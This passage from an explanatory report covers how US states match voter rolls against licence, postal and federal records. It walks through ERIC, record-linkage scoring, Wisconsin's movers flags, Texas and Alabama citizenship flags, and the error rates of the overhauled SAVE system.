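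Before a state sends its files, it hashes the birth dates, licence numbers and Social Security digits. A hash function turns a value into a string of characters that is impractical to reverse. Four digits allow only 10,000 possibilities, so anyone who knew the function could hash them all and find the match. ERIC's tool therefore mixes in a secret key. Every state uses the same tool, so the same birth date produces the same string in Utah and in Maine, and ERIC can compare the strings without reading the dates. This protects voters far better than Crosscheck's emailed passwords did, but a hash on its own shows only whether two values are identical. The string for March 14, 1981 looks nothing like the string for March 15, so ERIC has to rely on other fields to match a voter when a clerk has entered the date wrongly.

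ERIC matches the records with commercial software from Senzing, which groups every record that seems to describe the same person. For example, a mailing address on a driver's licence may connect two voter records that share too little to be linked directly. This method finds matches that comparing two lists would miss, but an early false link can also pull a stranger's records into the group. ERIC gives the example of a father and son with the same name and address, whom the software should keep apart by their birth dates.

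Each member can then request reports on its own voters. At its annual membership meeting, ERIC (2026) published the number of records in the four reports used for list maintenance.

| Report | Evidence behind a flag | Records, 2013 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In-state movers and updates | Newer activity in the state's own licence file | 29,619,266 |
| Cross-state movers | Newer registration or licence in another member state | 13,763,083 |
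| Duplicates | Two registrations in one state | 1,358,868 |
| Deceased | Entry in the Social Security death file | 650,744 |

These are counts of flags, and ERIC does not publish how many were correct. The first row also includes people who only updated their contact details. Members can request three other reports. One lists people who appear to have voted twice or in a dead person's name, and another lists matches with the NCOA file. The third lists licence holders who seem eligible to vote but have not registered, and it has produced about 63 million records since 2012.

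Until July 2025, ERIC members had to request at least one list-maintenance report a year, and they had 90 days to contact at least 95 percent of the voters in it. They also had to write to eligible but unregistered people at least once every two years. The members then voted unanimously to let each state choose which reports to request and when. A state that requests a report must still act on it within 90 days. If a voter appears to have moved, the state must at least contact them to correct the record or to learn enough to update or inactivate it, unless other official records show that the registration is right. States must also certify that they acted, but board minutes from ERIC (2026) show that its staff were still designing the certification survey in March 2026.

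### How a program weighs a match

ERIC's public account of its software doesn't include scoring rules. The standard theory behind such software is probabilistic record linkage, published in 1969 by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics bureau. Their method gives each pair of records a score, so strong agreement in one field can outweigh a discrepancy in another. An exact-match rule rejects a pair over any discrepancy. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of the field, cites a Georgia law under which a typing error, a different spelling or an outdated record could put a new registration on hold.

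The method needs two probabilities for every field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe one person. It is below 1 because clerks mistype and people marry and move. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe two different people. If the field agrees, the pair's score rises by

log₂(*m* ÷ *u*),

and if it disagrees, the score changes by

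log₂((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*)),

which is normally negative. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so the total shows how much likelier the whole pattern is for one person than for two.

Suppose a state compares a roll of 4 million voters with a file of 4 million licence holders, and 3.2 million people are in both. Daniel Novak, born on March 14, 1981, is registered at 12 Elm Street. The licence file lists a Daniel Novak with the same birth date at 80 Lake Road. The probabilities below are invented but plausible.

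| Field | *m* | *u* | Score if it agrees | Score if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.95 | 1 in 10,000 | +13.2 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 1 in 20,000 | +14.3 | −5.6 |
| Address | 0.80 | 1 in 1,000,000 | +19.6 | −2.3 |

The name and birth date agree and the address does not, so the pair scores 13.2 + 14.3 − 2.3 = 25.2. This pattern is about 37 million times more likely if the records belong to one Daniel Novak than if they belong to two. But only 3.2 million of the 16 trillion possible pairs between the two files, or one in 5 million, are real matches, so the odds that this pair is one man are about 37 to 5, a probability of 88 percent. Roughly one in eight pairs with this pattern would be two different people.

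The office uses two thresholds to decide what to do with each pair. If it wants to be 99 percent sure before it links two records automatically, the upper threshold here is 28.9. If it discards pairs that are more likely to be two people than one, the lower threshold is 22.3. A clerk reviews the pairs in between, including the Novak pair. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any tolerated rates of false and missed links, a rule of this form leaves the fewest pairs to review by hand. Comparing the last four digits of Social Security numbers would usually make the review unnecessary. Under similar assumptions, matching digits add about 13 points, enough to link the Novak records automatically, while differing digits subtract almost 6, enough to discard the pair.

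The value of *u* for names is an average, so it understates how often common names match by chance, which was a problem for Crosscheck. If one person in 1,000 has a name, agreement on it adds only 9.9 points, and the chance that the two records belong to one person falls to 43 percent. A careful program therefore uses a separate *u* for each name. Adding the scores also assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently, which is not true within families. A father and son who share a name often share an address too, so their records score too high unless birth dates are available to separate them.

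### What a new address can prove

Even a perfect match shows only that one person has two addresses on file. A flag for a move is correct only if the voter now lives at the second address, and neither licence records nor postal data can establish that.

A licence record contains the address its holder gave during a past transaction. *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2019 memorandum in which Wisconsin's election commission listed several ways these addresses had misled it. Some people had registered a vehicle at a business, a vacation home or their child's college address. Some students had obtained a licence while living temporarily away from home. Sometimes the "new" address was a post office box, or the old address with the street name spelled differently. People who divide the year between two homes cause similar errors,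 as do people who move away and come back, as they did for Crosscheck.

The NCOA file also contains no birth dates, so a program has to match it to the roll by name and address. When a son moves out of the home he shares with a father of the same name, his forwarding request matches his father's registration equally well. Some requests cover only a temporary absence. A forwarding request is therefore a good reason to send a confirmation notice, but it does not reliably show that the voter has left. Activists who prepare mass challenges from the same file face the same limits.

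### Wisconsin's movers poll books

It is hard to study how often such flags are wrong. The federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act restricts the release of licence data, and ERIC's agreement with its members forbids them to release the reports on movers unless an exception in that law applies. When Huber and colleagues asked Wisconsin for its list of flagged voters, the state refused. But an unusual decision by the state gave them another way to study the flags.

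In October 2017 ERIC reported that 341,855 Wisconsin voters might have moved. It had flagged them using Wisconsin's licence records, data from other member states and the NCOA file. The state's election commission sent a postcard to each voter's registered address, and 6,153 people replied that they still lived there. Because the NVRA does not bind Wisconsin, the commission removed the other 335,702 without the long wait that other states must observe. Some of them came to vote in the February 2018 primary. The commission restored 12,133 registrations because of doubts about the data, and for the state's next three elections it printed separate poll books listing the rest. Anyone in these "movers" poll books could vote after signing to confirm that they still lived at the old address.

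The researchers collected poll books, which are public in Wisconsin, from a random sample of wards and looked up the 60,145 voter numbers in copies of the statewide voter file from before and after the 2018 elections. Of these people, 17,035 had voted, 15,340 from a new address and 1,695 from the address that ERIC had flagged as out of date. Weighted to represent the whole state, those who voted from the flagged address number about 9,000, or 3.5 percent of everyone in the books. Including people who voted from the flagged address under a new voter number raises the share to about 4 percent.

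Four percent is a minimum because the researchers could recognize a wrong flag only when the person voted. In the data, someone who never moved but didn't vote in any of the three elections looks the same as someone who left the state. The file shows votes in those elections for only about 41 percent of Wisconsin's registered voters, so many eligible people in the books probably went uncounted. The estimate relies on voters' word that they still lived at the old address, but false declarations are unlikely to offset all the eligible non-voters it misses.

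The 4 percent also leaves out people whose registrations the commission had already recognized as valid. Adding the 6,153 who answered the postcard and the 12,133 whose registrations the commission restored to the roughly 9,700 who voted from the flagged address gives about 28,000 wrong flags out of 341,855, or 8 percent. Probably no more than 92 percent of ERIC's flags were therefore correct. An upper estimate of the error rate is harder to make. Among people in the poll books who voted somewhere in Wisconsin, about 9 percent voted at the flagged address. Huber and colleagues think that figure is too high, because a voter who stayed is easier to trace than one who moved. If it applied to everyone in the poll books, about 12 percent of the flags would be wrong.

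The errors affected minority registrants more often than white registrants. Using each registrant's predicted race, the researchers estimated that 2.7 percent of white people in the books voted at the flagged address, compared with 6.5 percent of minority registrants and about 8 percent of Black registrants. The gap remains among people who voted, so differences in turnout do not explain it. More than 21 percent of Black voters in the books and 17 percent of Hispanic voters used the flagged address, compared with about 10 percent of white voters. Comparing people within the same municipality shrinks the gap by about a third.

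Huber and colleagues found that apartment buildings and crowded households did not account for much of the difference, although they had expected otherwise because unit numbers and shared surnames complicate matching. People in multi-unit buildings were slightly less likely to vote at the flagged address, and so were people who lived with another registered voter. The researchers suspect that the cause is frequent moves, because minority voters move more often and each move adds another record to sort by date, but they could not see anyone's history of moves. Some of the difference may also reflect who received the postcard, trusted it and sent it back, rather than the matching itself, since the books list only people who did not return it.

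Of the postcards that produced no confirmation, the post office returned 83,743 as undeliverable, and 251,959 went unanswered. The researchers suggest that states treat the two groups differently, because a returned card is better evidence of a move than silence. This recommendation bears on the dispute in *Husted* over unanswered mail. They do not want their results used as an argument against ERIC. Most of the people it flagged had moved, and the researchers doubt that any method could avoid wrongful removals without leaving many outdated registrations in place.

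### The 2019 mailing and the lawsuit

Wisconsin tried again in October 2019, when the commission wrote to about 230,000 voters whom ERIC had flagged. After its experience in 2018, it planned to wait until 2021 to remove those who did not reply. The Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, a conservative law firm, sued, arguing that state law required the removal of anyone who did not answer within 30 days. In December, a county judge agreed and ordered the removals, but an appeals court overturned his order two months later, so the voters stayed on the roll for the 2020 presidential election.

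The new list had flaws like those of the old one. The data analysis for The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters* found more flags, and a higher rate of wrong ones, in non-white and low-income zip codes. Poorer areas may have had more flags because more people there had moved, but the higher error rate is harder to excuse.

According to The Fulcrum, about 129,000 registrations were still at stake in early 2021, in a state where fewer than 25,000 votes had separated the candidates in each of the last two presidential elections. That April the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the law firm by five votes to two. It held that the 30-day rule applied to municipal election officials and gave the state commission no duty to remove anyone. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the flags were accurate enough to act on.

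### The states that left

More than 30 states belonged to ERIC in 2022. Nine of them left in 2022 and 2023, according to a chronology in the Movement Advancement Project's *Membership in Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC)* (2026). Louisiana withdrew in January 2022 and Alabama a year later. Florida, Missouri, Ohio and West Virginia followed in March 2023, and Virginia, Iowa and Texas had left by the end of July. North Carolina and Oklahoma, which had never joined, passed laws that year forbidding membership.

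Officials in the departing states cited the protection of personal data, partisanship and disagreements over strategy, according to Ballotpedia (2026). The Royal Examiner's *Virginia joins Republican states pulling out of multi-state voter list program* reported that Virginia's elections commissioner, Susan Beals, also cited other states' departures. That reason had some merit, because ERIC can find a voter who moves between states only if both states are members. Officials in Ohio and Missouri had objected to the mailings that ERIC required states to send to unregistered people. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, wanted ERIC to reform its governance and suggested that states consider an alternative only if it refused.

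ERIC responds that state election officials of both parties run it and that it receives continuing support only from its members. It adds that states do not send it party affiliation, so nobody can target the mailings to unregistered people by party, and that federal tax law bars it from intervening in campaigns. These answers deal with privacy and party data better than with the complaint about compulsory mailings, which ERIC's members did not address until July 2025, two years after the last of the departing states left.

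Virginia is the only one of the nine states that left to return. Its legislature voted to rejoin in 2024, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bills. His successor, Abigail Spanberger, signed similar ones in 2026. Hawaii joined in 2025 and New York in 2026, and in May 2026 ERIC's members were 27 states and the District of Columbia.

The Washington Examiner's *Mullin asks DOJ to review voter data sharing* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin asked the Justice Department to look into possible violations of the driver-privacy law involving ERIC and another nonprofit, the Center for Election Innovation and Research. The center's director, David Becker, who helped to found ERIC, rejected the allegations against the center, according to Democracy Docket's *DHS threatens pro-voting group over its voter registration research*. A finding against ERIC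 would affect its accuracy, because without licence data it would have to match voter rolls directly, much as Crosscheck did.

### What replaced ERIC

States that left ERIC can still look for some of the changes it used to report to them. About 65 percent of the records in ERIC's list-maintenance reports concern people who moved or updated their details within one state, and a state can look for those in its own driver's licence file. Another 30 percent concern moves between states, which are much harder for a state to find alone.

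For *The Challenges of Voter List Maintenance After a State Leaves ERIC*, Manion and Kimball (2026) interviewed 17 election officials in six states, one state-level official and ERIC's directors. Every local official said that nobody had consulted them about leaving ERIC, and most had to scramble for data afterward, especially on people who had moved to another state. The officials disagreed about whether their rolls had become less accurate, but consistently said that keeping them accurate now took more work. All who gave an opinion wanted to rejoin. These findings are preliminary, come from a small group, and cover only workload and opinion, so they cannot settle whether the rolls became less accurate.

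The largest replacement is the Alabama Voter Integrity Database (AVID), which had grown to eleven states by September 2026, six of them former ERIC members. Its agreements focus on finding duplicate registrations by matching voter rolls. They generally do not set how often states must send their files, and AVID provides no technical staff for the matching. Manion and Kimball liken it to Crosscheck. Comparing rolls alone also misses people who have moved and obtained a new licence but have not yet registered at their new address. ERIC can find them through licence files. But AVID is free for its members and can cover states that refuse to join ERIC, so there is good reason to use both. Virginia has kept its state-to-state agreements since rejoining ERIC, according to the Virginia Department of Elections.

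Georgia and Kentucky also belong to both systems. Any of the three states could run the same voters through both, follow up on a random sample of those flagged and count how many had moved. None appears to have published such a test.

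## Citizenship flags from driver's licence records: Texas 2019 and Alabama 2024

Driver's licence files also record citizenship, and some states have used them to look for noncitizens on the voter roll. An immigrant who applies for a licence shows the agency a document such as a permanent resident card, and the agency notes that the applicant is not a citizen. Comparing those notes with the voter roll will flag some noncitizens who have registered, but it will also flag voters who have become citizens since they last visited the licence office.

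### Why the old entry stays

When an immigrant naturalizes, the state licence record does not change, so it can wrongly list a citizen as a foreign national for years. In Alabama a foreign national's licence can last four years and an identity card eight, and the state does not require new citizens to update their records before the card expires, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Julieta Garibay, who became a citizen in 2018, told Texas Public Radio that she knew of no rule requiring her to notify the Texas licence agency of the change.

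Having a federal alien registration number, or A-number, is even weaker evidence that someone is not a citizen. The Department of Homeland Security assigns these numbers to permanent residents and other immigrants. Almost everyone who naturalizes was first a permanent resident, according to the League of Women Voters' *Alabama Coalition for Immigrant Justice v. Allen*, so nearly every naturalized citizen has had an A-number.

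The Texas Civil Rights Project estimated in 2019 that 50,000 people in Texas became citizens each year, or about 100,000 over two years. Not all of them hold a licence or register to vote, but many do, and they can easily outnumber the noncitizens on the roll.

### Texas's list of 95,000

On January 25, 2019, Texas Secretary of State David Whitley announced that about 95,000 registered voters matched people whom the Department of Public Safety, which issues licences, had identified as noncitizens. About 58,000 of them had voted at least once. According to the Texas Secretary of State's *Secretary Whitley Issues Advisory On Voter Registration List Maintenance Activity* (2019), knowingly voting while ineligible was a felony, and the office had already given its data to the state attorney general, Ken Paxton. Paxton, Governor Greg Abbott and President Donald Trump repeated the claims, according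 to *Newly Naturalized Texas Citizens Can No Longer Be Targeted by Government* by Campaign Legal Center, which represented some of the voters who sued.

The matching was much stricter than Crosscheck's. Besides a first and last name, each pair of records had to share a full Social Security number, a licence number, or a birth date and the last four Social Security digits. Most pairs probably described one person. But Whitley's office had not compared the date of the licence record with the date of the registration, so it could not separate people who had registered while they were noncitizens from people who had naturalized first.

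In an order of February 27, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2019) put the number of names on the list at 98,000 and found that the state had quickly realized that 25,000 of them, about a quarter, did not belong there. By then, officials had identified about 80 people as ineligible, fewer than one in 1,000 of those listed. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of people listed who were ineligible, because most of the names were still unresolved after a month.

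In the *Motion to Dismiss or in the Alternative Stay Litigation or Transfer Venue* (2019), the Texas Secretary of State argued that the state's role was limited, because a 2013 law required the licence agency to share its data for this purpose and only county registrars could cancel a registration. The advisory had told counties to treat every record as a "WEAK" match, and they were free to take no action. The Secretary also argued that nobody had alleged that an eligible voter had lost a registration, and that any citizen who did lose one could regain it immediately by showing proof, even on Election Day.

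This describes the advisory accurately, but the state's other statements conflicted with it. The announcement said that a voter identified as a noncitizen "should receive" a notice demanding proof of citizenship, and that the county would cancel the registration if the voter did not reply within 30 days. In the advisory, the state also promised registrars "actionable information," according to the *Third Amended Complaint* (2019) filed by MALDEF, a Latino civil rights group. The names went to a prosecutor before any county had checked them.

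Voters and civil rights groups filed three federal suits, which Judge Fred Biery consolidated. He credited the state with a good-faith effort but called its letters to naturalized citizens "ham-handed and threatening." He barred counties from removing anyone on the list or sending further notices without his approval. He also compared the program with one that Florida abandoned in 2012, which began with 180,000 names and ended with 85 ineligible voters. Whitley apologized for not checking the data before releasing the list.

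The parties settled on April 26, and the state withdrew the advisory and paid $450,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs. Abbott had appointed Whitley in December, and Texas Senate Democrats had spent months blocking his confirmation over the list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas settles lawsuit over bungled search for illegal votes* (2019). The Senate never confirmed him, and he left office when the legislative session ended in May.

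### The settlement's matching rule

Campaign Legal Center's *Settlement Agreement* (2019) sets out the rule that replaced the advisory. The state may flag a voter only if all of these conditions hold:

- The voter has an unexpired licence or identity card and showed noncitizen documents at the last visit at which the agency issued or renewed it. The agency must have verified those documents through SAVE.
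- The licence record and the voter record match on the same identifiers that Texas had used in January.
- The registration took effect before the agency issued the card, or no more than 30 days after.

The third condition matters most. Someone who shows a permanent resident card in 2016, naturalizes in 2017 and registers in 2018 has registered lawfully, and the rule does not flag them. Someone who registers in 2016 and shows a permanent resident card in 2018 was probably a noncitizen when registering. The rule allows for 30 days because a Texas registration takes effect 30 days after the voter submits the form, so in practice it flags people who applied to register on or before the day they received the card.

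The agreement keeps the label "weak matches" for flagged registrations and forbids counties to cancel them immediately. Counties may investigate first, and then write to the voter for proof of citizenship, such as a passport, a birth certificate or a naturalization certificate. The licence agency must also send a daily update of flagged people whose records now show citizenship. The Texas Secretary of State sent counties the revised procedure in *Election Advisory No. 2021-11* (2021).

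### Alabama's 3,251 registrations

Alabama repeated Texas's mistake five years later. On August 13, 2024, Secretary of State Wes Allen announced that 3,251 registered voters had received "noncitizen identification numbers" from the Department of Homeland Security. He told county registrars to make all of them inactive and begin removing those who were not citizens. The Alabama Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Wes Allen Implements Process to Remove Noncitizens* (2024) acknowledged that some might since have naturalized. Allen still sent the whole list to the state attorney general, Steve Marshall, for possible prosecution.

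The state took 1,241 of the names from licence and identity card records and the other 2,010 from unemployment claims made since January 2020 in which the applicant had ticked a "noncitizen" box. It did not check whether the entries in either file were older than the voter registrations. More than 50 of the people it flagged had already shown the state's licence agency a naturalization or citizenship certificate.

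Saul Jimenez renewed his foreign national's licence shortly before his 2022 naturalization ceremony and registered to vote soon after it. He took time off work to renew the licence again before trying to correct his registration. Roald Hazelhoff had claimed unemployment benefits before he became a citizen. The list also included people who had always been citizens. The unemployment file recorded Jennifer Berg, who was born in the United States, as a noncitizen, although she had never completed an application for benefits. The state later admitted in the Alabama Secretary of State's *Answer to the United States of America's Complaint* (2024) that some native-born citizens had wrongly identified themselves as noncitizens to the labor department.

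Each voter received a letter with two forms, one to register again and one to request removal from the roll. By October 8 the state had recorded 159 people as having removed themselves. Some were eligible voters who had sent the removal form by accident or on confusing advice from local officials, according to court documents cited by Alabama Public Radio (2024).

The state's own figures show how often the list was wrong. By early October, 1,049 of the voters were active again, according to the Alabama Secretary of State's *State Defendants' Response in Opposition to United States of America's Motion* (2024). On October 11 the licence agency returned a list covering 1,462 people to Allen's office, which that evening told registrars to reactivate 1,025 more voters. The two groups add up to 2,074, and

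2,074 ÷ 3,251 ≈ 64 percent.

At least 64 percent of the flags were therefore wrong. This calculation relies partly on voters' sworn statements of citizenship, which the state accepted. It also counts every unresolved name as a noncitizen, which strongly favors the program. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Motion Hearing* (2024), Judge Anna Manasco found that the state had identified at least four noncitizens, "perhaps as many as ten, perhaps more." She also found that nobody had established how many of the roughly 1,000 remaining voters were eligible.

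Allen's chief of staff, Clay Helms, testified that when they began, he and Allen had no idea how high the error rate would be. They could have found out by checking a sample. The office cleared 1,025 names within hours of receiving the licence agency's list in October, so it could probably have cleared many of them before mailing any letters in August.

### Alabama's defence and the injunction

Alabama argued that the federal government was largely to blame. Allen had first asked the immigration service for a list of noncitizens in October 2023. It eventually refused and pointed him to SAVE, which then required an A-number for each person. In July 2024 federal officials mentioned that two Alabama agencies already had access to SAVE, and Allen's office took this as a suggestion to use those agencies' data. His next letter, which proposed a data-sharing agreement, got no reply. Alabama also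 stressed that it had removed nobody against their will. The voters it had made inactive could still vote after filling in a form at the polls, as could more than 400,000 other inactive voters, and would not lose their registration until after the 2028 election. The letters had also prompted a few noncitizens to come off the roll, which the state thought better than prosecuting them after they had voted.

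The complaint about federal help is fair, since current federal records would have resolved many cases, but the state also ignored the dates in its own files. The point about inactive status is partly right, because an eligible voter who ignored the letter could still have voted by completing a form at the polls. But the August letter did not mention that form, and told recipients they were "on the path for removal." A second letter in September corrected this for the 2,428 people who had not yet responded. Neither argument justifies the referral to Marshall, which Allen had not corrected by the time of the hearing.

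Manasco ruled on October 16 that Alabama had violated the quiet period by starting a systematic program 84 days before the election. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Preliminary Injunction* (2024) required the state to restore the inactive voters, except those who had asked to be removed or were ineligible for other reasons, and to write to all of them. Allen also had to tell Marshall which people he had referred by mistake. The order expired the day after the election.

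No court made a final ruling on the Alabama program. In March 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice, by then under the Trump administration, dropped its suit in order to give Alabama "time and space" to develop a lawful process. According to the League of Women Voters, the private plaintiffs withdrew after the state agreed to end the program.

In January 2026 Allen said that his office had found 186 noncitizens on the roll, 25 of whom had voted, as StateScoop reported. Alabama Political Reporter (2026) noted that no court had established their status and that the office had removed people who simply did not respond. Even if all 186 were noncitizens on the 2024 list, and all 159 people recorded as removing themselves were noncitizens too, together they would make up only about 11 percent of the list.

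### What comparing the dates would fix

The table shows how a plain match and the Texas date condition treat five kinds of voter.

| Order of events | Eligible now? | Plain match | Date condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncitizen record, naturalization, registration | Yes | Flag | No flag |
| Registration, then noncitizen record, no naturalization | No | Flag | Flag |
| Noncitizen record, then registration, no naturalization | No | Flag | No flag |
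| Registration, noncitizen record, naturalization | Yes, though the first registration was invalid | Flag | Flag |
| Registration by a citizen, then a mistaken noncitizen record | Yes | Flag | Flag |

The date condition removes the error in the first row, which the plaintiffs in both states complained of, so Jimenez and Hazelhoff would not have received letters. However, it misses noncitizens who register after getting a licence, as the third row shows. It often flags them at their next renewal, when they show noncitizen documents again and the new record is later than the registration.

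The settlement's daily updates help new citizens only if they have told the licence agency (fourth row), so Whitley overstated its effect when he said it would end "the impact of any list maintenance activity on naturalized U.S. citizens." In the fifth row, the other parts of the Texas rule help more than the date does. Texas requires documents that the agency has verified, so a ticked box on a benefits form would not count, and this requirement alone would have excluded all 2,010 of Alabama's unemployment flags. A person who shows an outdated resident card out of habit can still be flagged wrongly.

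The condition also depends on how a state defines the registration date. Some states' files record the date of the latest change, so a noncitizen who registered years ago and has just reported a new address will look like someone who registered after the licence visit. In a state where registration takes effect at once, Texas's 30-day margin would wrongly flag people who naturalized and registered within a month of renewing a licence.

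Asking flagged voters for current proof of citizenship catches many of the remaining mistakes, but only among those who reply. Under the Texas Secretary of State's *Election Advisory No. 2024-19* (2024), a flagged voter who does not prove citizenship within 30 days of the notice loses the registration. Most people who receive a notice to confirm their address never reply, and there is little reason to expect naturalized citizens to answer official mail much more often. Counties can reduce these losses by checking government records for proof before sending notices, as Texas allows. In 2025 Texas turned to SAVE, which can draw on federal naturalization records that state licence files lack.

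## The federal citizenship check: SAVE in 2025 and 2026

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs SAVE. The federal government set it up in the 1980s so that offices providing unemployment insurance, health care and other benefits could check whether an immigrant qualified. Until 2025 it was of little use for checking voter rolls, because it gave no information on citizens born in the United States and could look up only one person at a time. An overhaul that year let states upload their entire rolls, as Texas did. The new SAVE produces far shorter lists of suspected noncitizens than Texas and Alabama had drawn from their own files, and a larger share of the people on them are probably noncitizens. But it often makes the same kind of mistake, treating an old record of someone's status as current.

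### SAVE before 2025

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for voting rights, describes the old procedure. An official entered one person's name, birth date and DHS immigration number. SAVE checked these against certain federal databases and reported the person as a citizen, a noncitizen or unconfirmed. If SAVE did not confirm citizenship, the election office's agreement with USCIS required the office to request a second, manual search of other federal records.

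The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that USCIS lacked sufficient controls to ensure that agencies took that second step. EPIC (2026), a privacy group suing over the overhaul, cited this finding in a comment on a federal housing rule.

Election offices could use SAVE but rarely did. Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, list the obstacles: USCIS charged state and local agencies for each query, and each query required an immigration number, which election offices seldom have. This is why SAVE was little help to Alabama in 2024. One advantage of requiring the number was that it led straight to the person's immigration file, where DHS records a naturalization.

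### What the overhaul changed

In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give state and local officials a way to verify the citizenship of registered voters and applicants, and ordered the Social Security Administration to open its records for these checks. USCIS had 30 days to remake SAVE, according to an investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. David Jennings, a senior USCIS official, told activists on a video call that June that his staff had "tested it and deployed it" in two weeks. USCIS worked with the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. The two announced the overhaul on May 22, calling the new SAVE "a single, reliable source" for verifying citizenship nationwide (quoted in the Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship*, 2025).

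| Before 2025 | After the overhaul | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A fee for each query | No fee for state and local agencies | Checking a whole roll at no charge |
| One person at a time | Bulk upload of thousands of records | Checking a whole roll in practice |
| DHS immigration number required | Social Security number, or its last four digits | Searching with data that election offices hold |
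| No Social Security data | Social Security records, and more State Department data | Confirming citizens born in the United States |

Friedman and Orey report that 26 states had an agreement with USCIS to use SAVE or were negotiating one by early November 2025, and that 101 election offices in 29 states had registered by October 2026. State voting agencies had submitted more than 46 million queries by October 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reported that about 60 million voter names had been run through SAVE by May 2026.

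USCIS was still adding data to SAVE while the first states uploaded their rolls. Texas had submitted more than 18 million registrations by September 2025, but USCIS did not add the passport records that later cleared some flagged voters until that autumn or winter. Some of the errors described below may therefore be less common in later searches.

### One record from upload to letter

Suppose a woman moved from Peru to the United States on a work visa in 2008 and got a Social Security number that year. She became a citizen in 2019 and then registered to vote. Her state now runs its voter roll through SAVE. The steps that follow come mainly from the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) and from emails between state and federal officials that The Texas Tribune and ProPublica obtained.

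1. The state uploads her name, her birth date and the last four digits of her Social Security number.
2. SAVE passes these to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a matching person. It returns her full name, birth date, full Social Security number and citizenship entry to DHS. DHS therefore receives all nine digits even though the state sent four.
3. If the entry lists her as a citizen, SAVE confirms her and the search ends, as it does for most voters. But her entry dates from 2008 and lists her as a foreign national.
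4. DHS then searches its other databases. Her naturalization is on record there, but SAVE can search that record only by her immigration number, which it cannot always find. If she has a passport, the passport data may clear her.
5. If nothing does, SAVE asks the state to resubmit the query with more information, and USCIS staff can check her case by hand.
6. If SAVE still cannot confirm her citizenship, the state has to write to her and ask for proof.

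The overhaul dropped the immigration number from the query, which made it possible to check a whole roll but removed the most reliable way to find naturalization records. A USCIS employee acknowledged the problem to Missouri officials around the end of 2025 and said improvements might take until March.

The order of the search also means that if a Social Security record wrongly lists a noncitizen as a citizen, nothing prompts SAVE to check further. The error rates below cover only the people SAVE flags, so they do not measure how often it confirms noncitizens as citizens.

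### Why SAVE flags citizens

Unlike Florida's felon search, SAVE usually finds the right person, but its information about their citizenship can be out of date. Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they naturalize, and several audits have found that the Social Security Administration's citizenship records are out of date or incomplete. The agency has acknowledged this in a letter, according to the Fair Elections Center's *Voting Rights Project*. The center, a voting-rights group, obtained the letter while suing over a state law that told officials to run certain voters through SAVE.

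Manual checks correct many of these entries, but not all of the other errors. According to The Washington Times, USCIS told Congress that its manual checks are most often wrong about two groups of citizens. Some were born abroad as citizens and never obtained an official record of their citizenship. Others came as children with permanent residence and became citizens automatically through a parent but did not update their records, so government databases may still list them as green card holders.

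They may also find it hardest to answer the state's letter. A naturalized citizen should have a certificate from the ceremony, but someone who became a citizen automatically at age nine may have no document that shows it until they apply for a passport or a certificate of citizenship.

### The Bipartisan Policy Center study

The Bipartisan Policy Center published the first systematic study of SAVE's results on December 7, 2026. The center had detailed data from four jurisdictions, where SAVE had wrongly flagged hundreds of citizens, according to *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026). Overall, SAVE flagged 0.018 percent of the voters it checked as possible noncitizens, and at least 22 percent of the people flagged were citizens. The center thinks the true share is "likely higher," according to *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS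 database are citizens* (Stella, 2026), an article for Democracy Docket, a news site founded by the Democratic election lawyer Marc Elias.

As in Wisconsin and Alabama, the share is a minimum because officials can count only the wrong flags they know about.

The two percentages look hard to reconcile until they are applied to a roll. For a state with ten million registered voters:

10,000,000 × 0.018 percent = 1,800 flags

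1,800 × 22 percent = 396 flagged citizens

396 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.004 percent

SAVE would be wrong about one record in 25,000, but about more than one in five of the voters it flags. Someone deciding whether to run the check at all might reasonably look at the first rate, but a clerk with a list of flagged voters needs the second, because everyone on that list is one of the 1,800 flagged. SAVE's precision, the share of flags that are correct, is at most 78 percent.

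News reports have confused the share of flagged voters who were wrongly flagged with the share of all voters who were, as they did with Crosscheck. A line above Nissenbaum's article says that SAVE improperly flags at least one in five voters, which would mean two million wrong flags in a state with ten million voters. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) correctly gives the figure as a share of those flagged.

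The two rates may not come from the same sample. Nissenbaum reports the 22 percent error rate for the four jurisdictions with detailed data, while Stella gives the 0.018 percent flag rate as a share of the millions of voters checked. If the flag rate covers more places than the error rate, multiplying them assumes that flags were wrong equally often in the other places. The 396 therefore illustrates how the rates combine and is not a forecast for any state.

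The errors also fall unevenly on voters. Almost everyone SAVE flags by mistake was born abroad, because the outdated and missing records are theirs. If one million of the ten million voters were born abroad and all 396 errors were among them, their risk would be about one in 2,500, ten times the average for the whole roll. Voters born in the United States would face almost no risk.

The center found that SAVE performs "poorly" as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen. Jack Friedman, the lead author, said SAVE can confirm the citizenship of most voters, but its noncitizen results "need to be carefully vetted with additional information." The center also proposed that Congress add a citizenship check to a Social Security service that election offices already use to verify new registrations.

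SAVE is more reliable for confirming that voters are citizens than for identifying voters to remove. A confirmation rests on a federal record of citizenship, while a flag may mean only that SAVE did not find one.

### Texas

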